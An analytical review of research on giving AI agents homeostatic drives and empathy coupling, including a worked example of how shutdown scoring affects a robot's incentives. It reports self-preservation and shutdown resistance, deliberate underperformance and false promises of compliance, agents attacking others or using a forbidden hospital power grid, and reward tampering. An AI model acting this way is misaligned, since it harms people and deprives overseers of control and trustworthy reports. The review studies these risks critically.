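Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, call a body *vulnerable* if its internal state affects the agent's ability to regulate that state. For example, an animal too weak to hunt gets weaker. The simulated agent of Laurencon and colleagues was vulnerable because fatigue left it unable to run and then unable to walk. The sweeping robot would be vulnerable if a low battery slowed its motor, since it would then take longest to reach the dock when it most needed to charge.

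The regulated variable can be something other than energy. *Need is All You Need* (2022) describes a network that classifies images of digits or clothing. Classifying can excite or inhibit the network's own neurons and so change how fast it learns.

The wider proposal comes from Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They point out that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. Living things have their own overarching goal, to stay alive, and feelings reflect how well that is going. A machine that people keep powered and at a comfortable temperature has no use for such feelings. Man and Damasio would therefore build robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in the skin threatens the parts underneath and the robot can detect it. They expect such a robot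 to find its own ways of staying intact and to become more intelligent in the process, as they believe animals did.

In Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio respond to the worry about dangerous robots. They think a robot with feelings would be safe if it also had access to the feelings of others, and they propose two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". They expect an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and other people's to make it behave ethically. The article calls this a bit optimistic. Candia-Rivera doubts that such machines would have any real concern, because a designer still sets their objectives and their internal variables only imitate what matters to a living thing.

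*Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), by Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and colleagues, extends the argument. They object that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings and respond suitably, which a human sociopath can also do. They argue that a machine needs to be vulnerable itself and to share the feelings of others. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

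Crable also describes a software version, for which Damasio has received a US patent. Bad behaviour would upset the balance of internal variables representing the AI's "integrity" or "health", and good behaviour would restore it. But if these variables fall only when the developers' code detects bad behaviour, this amounts to an ordinary penalty and works only for behaviour the code can detect. Unlike a cut in the skin, a drop in these variables also does the machine no harm unless the developers arrange for that separately.

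### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man tested whether sharing another agent's feelings leads an agent to help it. They based their first experiment on brown capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none. In the simulation, one agent, the possessor, has food, while the other, the partner, can only wait.

Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, and it stays low until the agent gets food. The possessor can eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass the food, which makes the partner's energy high. If either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row, the run ends. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, and the possessor's reward is the reduction in its drive. In some conditions, this drive also includes the partner's:

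D = D(possessor) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5

Yoshida and Man trained 20 possessors in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Drive includes the partner's | Learns to keep both alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Possessors with uncoupled drives rarely passed food, even when they could see the partner's energy. Possessors with coupled drives that could not see the partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those that could see it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low. Yoshida and Man plot the sharing rates but do not state them as numbers.

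The pattern was the same in two larger worlds. In the first, the partner sits at one end of a five-square corridor and the food is at the other, so the possessor takes about ten steps to fetch and deliver each of the partner's meals. In the second, both agents move around an open field. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7, as occasionally happens by accident, can't move until the other feeds it. Only agents with coupled drives learned to rescue each other.

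Even a selfish agent had some reason to keep its partner alive in the field, because it might later need the partner to rescue it. This reason was weak, though. Each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident at each step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it looked only about 100 steps ahead, so its chance of an accident in that time was about 5 per cent.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, from 2025, the possessor had to infer the partner's energy from the partner's "expression", five numbers that a fixed network calculates from an agent's energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to its partner. In the corridor, pairs with coupled drives survived an average of 2,147 to 2,812 steps, depending on what else the possessor could observe. Pairs without coupling lasted an average of 295 to 368 steps, close to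 the 333 steps a partner starting at its setpoint takes to starve.

The main result is less surprising than it sounds because the agents that helped were the ones rewarded for helping. With the coupled drive, the possessor's reward is its own relief plus half of its partner's. The experiments still support Christov-Moore and colleagues' warning that an agent can recognise a need without being motivated to meet it. But the experiments don't show that vulnerability makes agents care, because Yoshida and Man never compared vulnerable agents with invulnerable ones. In the first experiment, agents helped even though low energy didn't reduce either agent's ability to act.

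The result also depends on the choice of reward. Each run ended if the partner starved, but a well-fed possessor lost no reward when that happened, because it had no drive left to reduce. With a bonus for every step survived, a possessor that could see its partner's hunger would have had a selfish reason to share.

### How much coupling is enough?

In the first experiment, suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. Passing the food lowers the partner's drive by 2.94, which the possessor weights by w, but brings a 10 per cent chance that the possessor's own drive rises by 2.94. Over one step, passing is therefore worthwhile if w is above 0.1. If both have low energy, the possessor should feed itself first unless w is above 1. With w at 0.5, it passes the food when its own energy is high but feeds itself first when both are low.

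Yoshida and Man did not vary the coupling weight w, which sets how much the partner's shortfall adds to the agent's own. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) varied this weight in a simpler agent that follows handwritten equations and plans ahead but does not learn its policy. In one task, the agent has a single item of food and can eat it or give it to the partner. In the other, it has to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to the partner.

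| Task | Final energy without coupling: agent, partner | Final energy with coupling: agent, partner |
|---|---|---|
| One item of food | 0.79, 0.19 | 0.54, 0.44 |
| Corridor | 0.745, 0.02 | 0.605, 0.27 |

With coupling, the agent helped in every run and ended with less energy itself, but it never helped without coupling, even when it had access to the partner's state. Both tasks are deterministic, so the help rates of 0 and 100 per cent each come from the same outcome repeated in every run. Sanyal also acknowledges that the design guarantees that seeing the partner's state is not enough to make the agent help, because without coupling nothing about the partner can affect the agent's score.

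Whether the agent helped depended on both the coupling weight and the conditions. With one item of food, it switched from eating the food to passing it at a weight of about 0.91. In the corridor, it already helped at 0.25, the lowest nonzero weight Sanyal tried, as long as living and moving used little energy. When these used more, it did not help at any weight up to 1. A designer who tested an agent only in easy conditions could therefore wrongly conclude that it would keep helping when its own needs became harder to meet.

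### Is being switched off a loss?

For most goals, survival is useful only as a means. A robot whose goal is to get parcels delivered may have no incentive to resist being replaced by one that delivers them just as well. But if its goal is to keep itself intact, a replacement does not serve that goal, and survival is rewarded directly. Whether shutdown then counts as a loss depends on how the designer scores the end of an episode.

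Suppose someone wants to switch off the sweeping robot permanently while its battery is 3 units below target. As before, the robot can charge one unit per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows how much more total reward the robot gets by staying on than by accepting shutdown. A negative number means it gets more reward by accepting shutdown.

| How shutdown is scored | Reward is drive reduction: 3 units short | Reward is drive reduction: at target | Reward is minus the drive: 3 units short | Reward is minus the drive: at target |
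|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring stops | 8.5 | 0 | −4.9 | 0 |
| Charge counts as fixed at its last level forever | 8.5 | 0 | 85.1 | 0 |
| Battery counts as empty forever | 48.5 | 49 | 485.1 | 490 |
| Battery counts as on target forever | −0.5 | 0 | −4.9 | 0 |

The battery and setpoint are the same in every row, yet the robot may prefer shutdown, be indifferent to it or have a strong reason to prevent it. The third row comes closest to what Man and Damasio propose, because a machine that treats its own integrity as a need should treat its destruction as a complete loss of integrity. That loss is bounded, but with drive reduction a robot at its target loses 49, more than five times the 9 it could gain by recharging from 3 units below target.

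A designer who adds a penalty for death to keep the agent from learning to die early could reach the third row by accident. If the code treats a dead battery and an operator's shutdown as the same event, the agent has the same reason to avoid both. The code should distinguish the two and penalize the agent for running the battery flat, but not for being switched off on purpose.

Scoring an authorised shutdown as a return to target creates the opposite problem, because a robot in difficulty would gain by getting itself switched off. To make the robot indifferent to shutdown, the designer could give it, when it is switched off, exactly the reward it would have earned by staying on, which is 8.5 in this example. That requires an accurate estimate of the future reward, and an indifferent robot still has no reason of its own to keep the off switch working.

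*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an agent with no doubt about its objective gains by disabling its off switch, unless the person holding the switch always decides rationally. An agent with a fixed setpoint usually has that certainty. Crable adds that threatening an AI with shutdown for bad behaviour may only encourage it to avoid detection. A vulnerable AI would respond more to such a threat, but it would also have more reason to hide its bad behaviour.

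### Survival behaviour in language models

Language models can act to preserve themselves without being given a homeostatic drive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models in a simulated world where moving uses energy, food restores it, and agents die when they run out. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

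In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. These percentages are imprecise because they appear to come from only six trials per condition, so 83 per cent means five out of six. When the prompt added that the agent was playing a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in one trial instead of five and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before.

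Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, but the drop fits at least as well with a model that continues whatever kind of story the prompt suggests. They are probably right that the behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

In another test, the researchers told agents to collect treasure to the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell to 33 per cent for four models, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. This is weak evidence that the four models put survival ahead of the task, because an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure. Even the models that complied got only about half as far north as on the safe path.

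Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave agents a way to survive that harms people. Four copies of the same model have to survive for 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a forbidden grid described in the prompt as supplying hospitals and homes. Some of the 11 models almost never used the grid, while others used it even when they had enough power to survive without it. Nearly half of the models used it substantially more when power was scarce. Almost none of the agents gave each other power, although equal shares of the battery would have kept all four alive even in the hardest setting.

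The two researchers then added affect-like variables for guilt and satisfaction. Guilt rose when an agent used the grid, and satisfaction rose when it gave power away. Once a variable passed a threshold, a description of the feeling appeared in the agent's prompt. This cut use of the grid by up to 54 per cent, and some agents apologised or gave power to others to make amends. It's unclear how much the variables contributed, since a fixed reminder in the prompt might have had a similar effect.

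In a much broader study, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 current models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown, handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own mistake. Agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of the episodes where agents did this, the step the person needed never happened.

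The researchers designed the main scenarios to put strong pressure on the agents, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The count also includes agents that handed the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43 per cent of its cases. The 35 per cent of all cases in which the agent promised to take the step but never did are harder to excuse. A person who read only the conversation would have thought the agent had complied.

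The severity of the loss mattered, as it does in the shutdown table. The agent blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of episodes when it faced permanent deletion, but in 12 per cent when it faced restrictions instead. In a separate comparison, an agent deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when doing well meant being replaced and having its weights deleted, but in only 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. Agents resisted most often, in 69 per cent of episodes, when asked to give up access or computing power, which an energy drive would give them a further reason to defend.

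*Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under such threats to a self-preservation trait that researchers can adjust inside the model, much as Sofroniew and colleagues adjusted desperation. If this adjustment works reliably, developers could try to reduce the trait in models that learned it from text. Building an integrity drive into the same models would work against that effort.

### Whose needs should the agent regulate?

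The coupled drive in Yoshida and Man's experiments has one term for the agent and one for its partner. The partner's term makes the agent help, and the agent's own term competes with it. An agent with only the partner's term would help at least as readily and would value its own energy only as a means of helping. A care robot built this way would still charge its battery, because it needs power to help anyone. For a machine that serves people, this design seems a better starting point than giving it needs of its own and then coupling them to ours.

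However, the agent would still have reasons to stay on if its own needs were removed. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Concern for others can therefore make an agent resist shutdown more often. In this case somebody can simply copy the notes first, but an agent that believes nobody else will look after its patient is harder to reassure.

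Coupling can also lead to favouritism, because the drive covers only the individuals the designer included. An agent coupled to its owner's hunger has no reason not to take somebody else's food to feed the owner. Coupling AI agents to each other is riskier still if people need one of them to shut another down. Zhang and colleagues' agents sometimes resisted shutting down a related agent, such as another copy of the same model. In 70 per cent of those cases, they intervened directly, for example by cancelling the shutdown.

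An agent may also help others too much. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates five small language models that use energy for every word they generate, with larger models using more, and earn it back by answering exam questions. When each agent had to maximise its own energy, none gave any away. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, which is like raising the coupling weight from 0 to 1, donations made up 29 per cent of the actions of one of the smallest models. Almost all donations went to the two largest models, which earned less than half the energy they used. The model that donated most ran out of energy in two of five runs, and no agent earned more than it used. The agents were rescuing those that had run out, even though this lowered the total they were supposed to maximise.

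To help, an agent must also read the other's state accurately. When Sanyal gave the agent an incorrect signal of its partner's energy, the agent stopped helping. Yoshida and Man's agents could learn to read their partners' states from their own expressions because both produced expressions with the same network. People and machines don't share such a network, and people often hide distress or show it in different ways.

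An agent that reads another's distress accurately can still tamper with the signal by relieving the signs of distress without treating the cause. Yoshida and Man's agents could change a partner's expression only by changing the partner's energy, but a care robot could sedate a patient or discourage complaints. Mohammadi and Yavari's satisfaction variable has a similar weakness, since it also rises a little when an agent merely sits at the discussion table with others.

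A robot rewarded for relieving a patient's hunger could also earn reward by looking away. Suppose the patient is 3 units short of food, and the robot adds half the square of this shortfall, or 4.5, to its own drive. The robot's reward is the reduction in its drive, so feeding the patient one unit lowers the added term to 2 and earns 2.5. If the robot's code counts only patients it can see, leaving the room lowers the term to zero and earns 4.5. To prevent this, the robot should keep its last estimate of the patient's hunger and let it grow until there is evidence that the patient has eaten.
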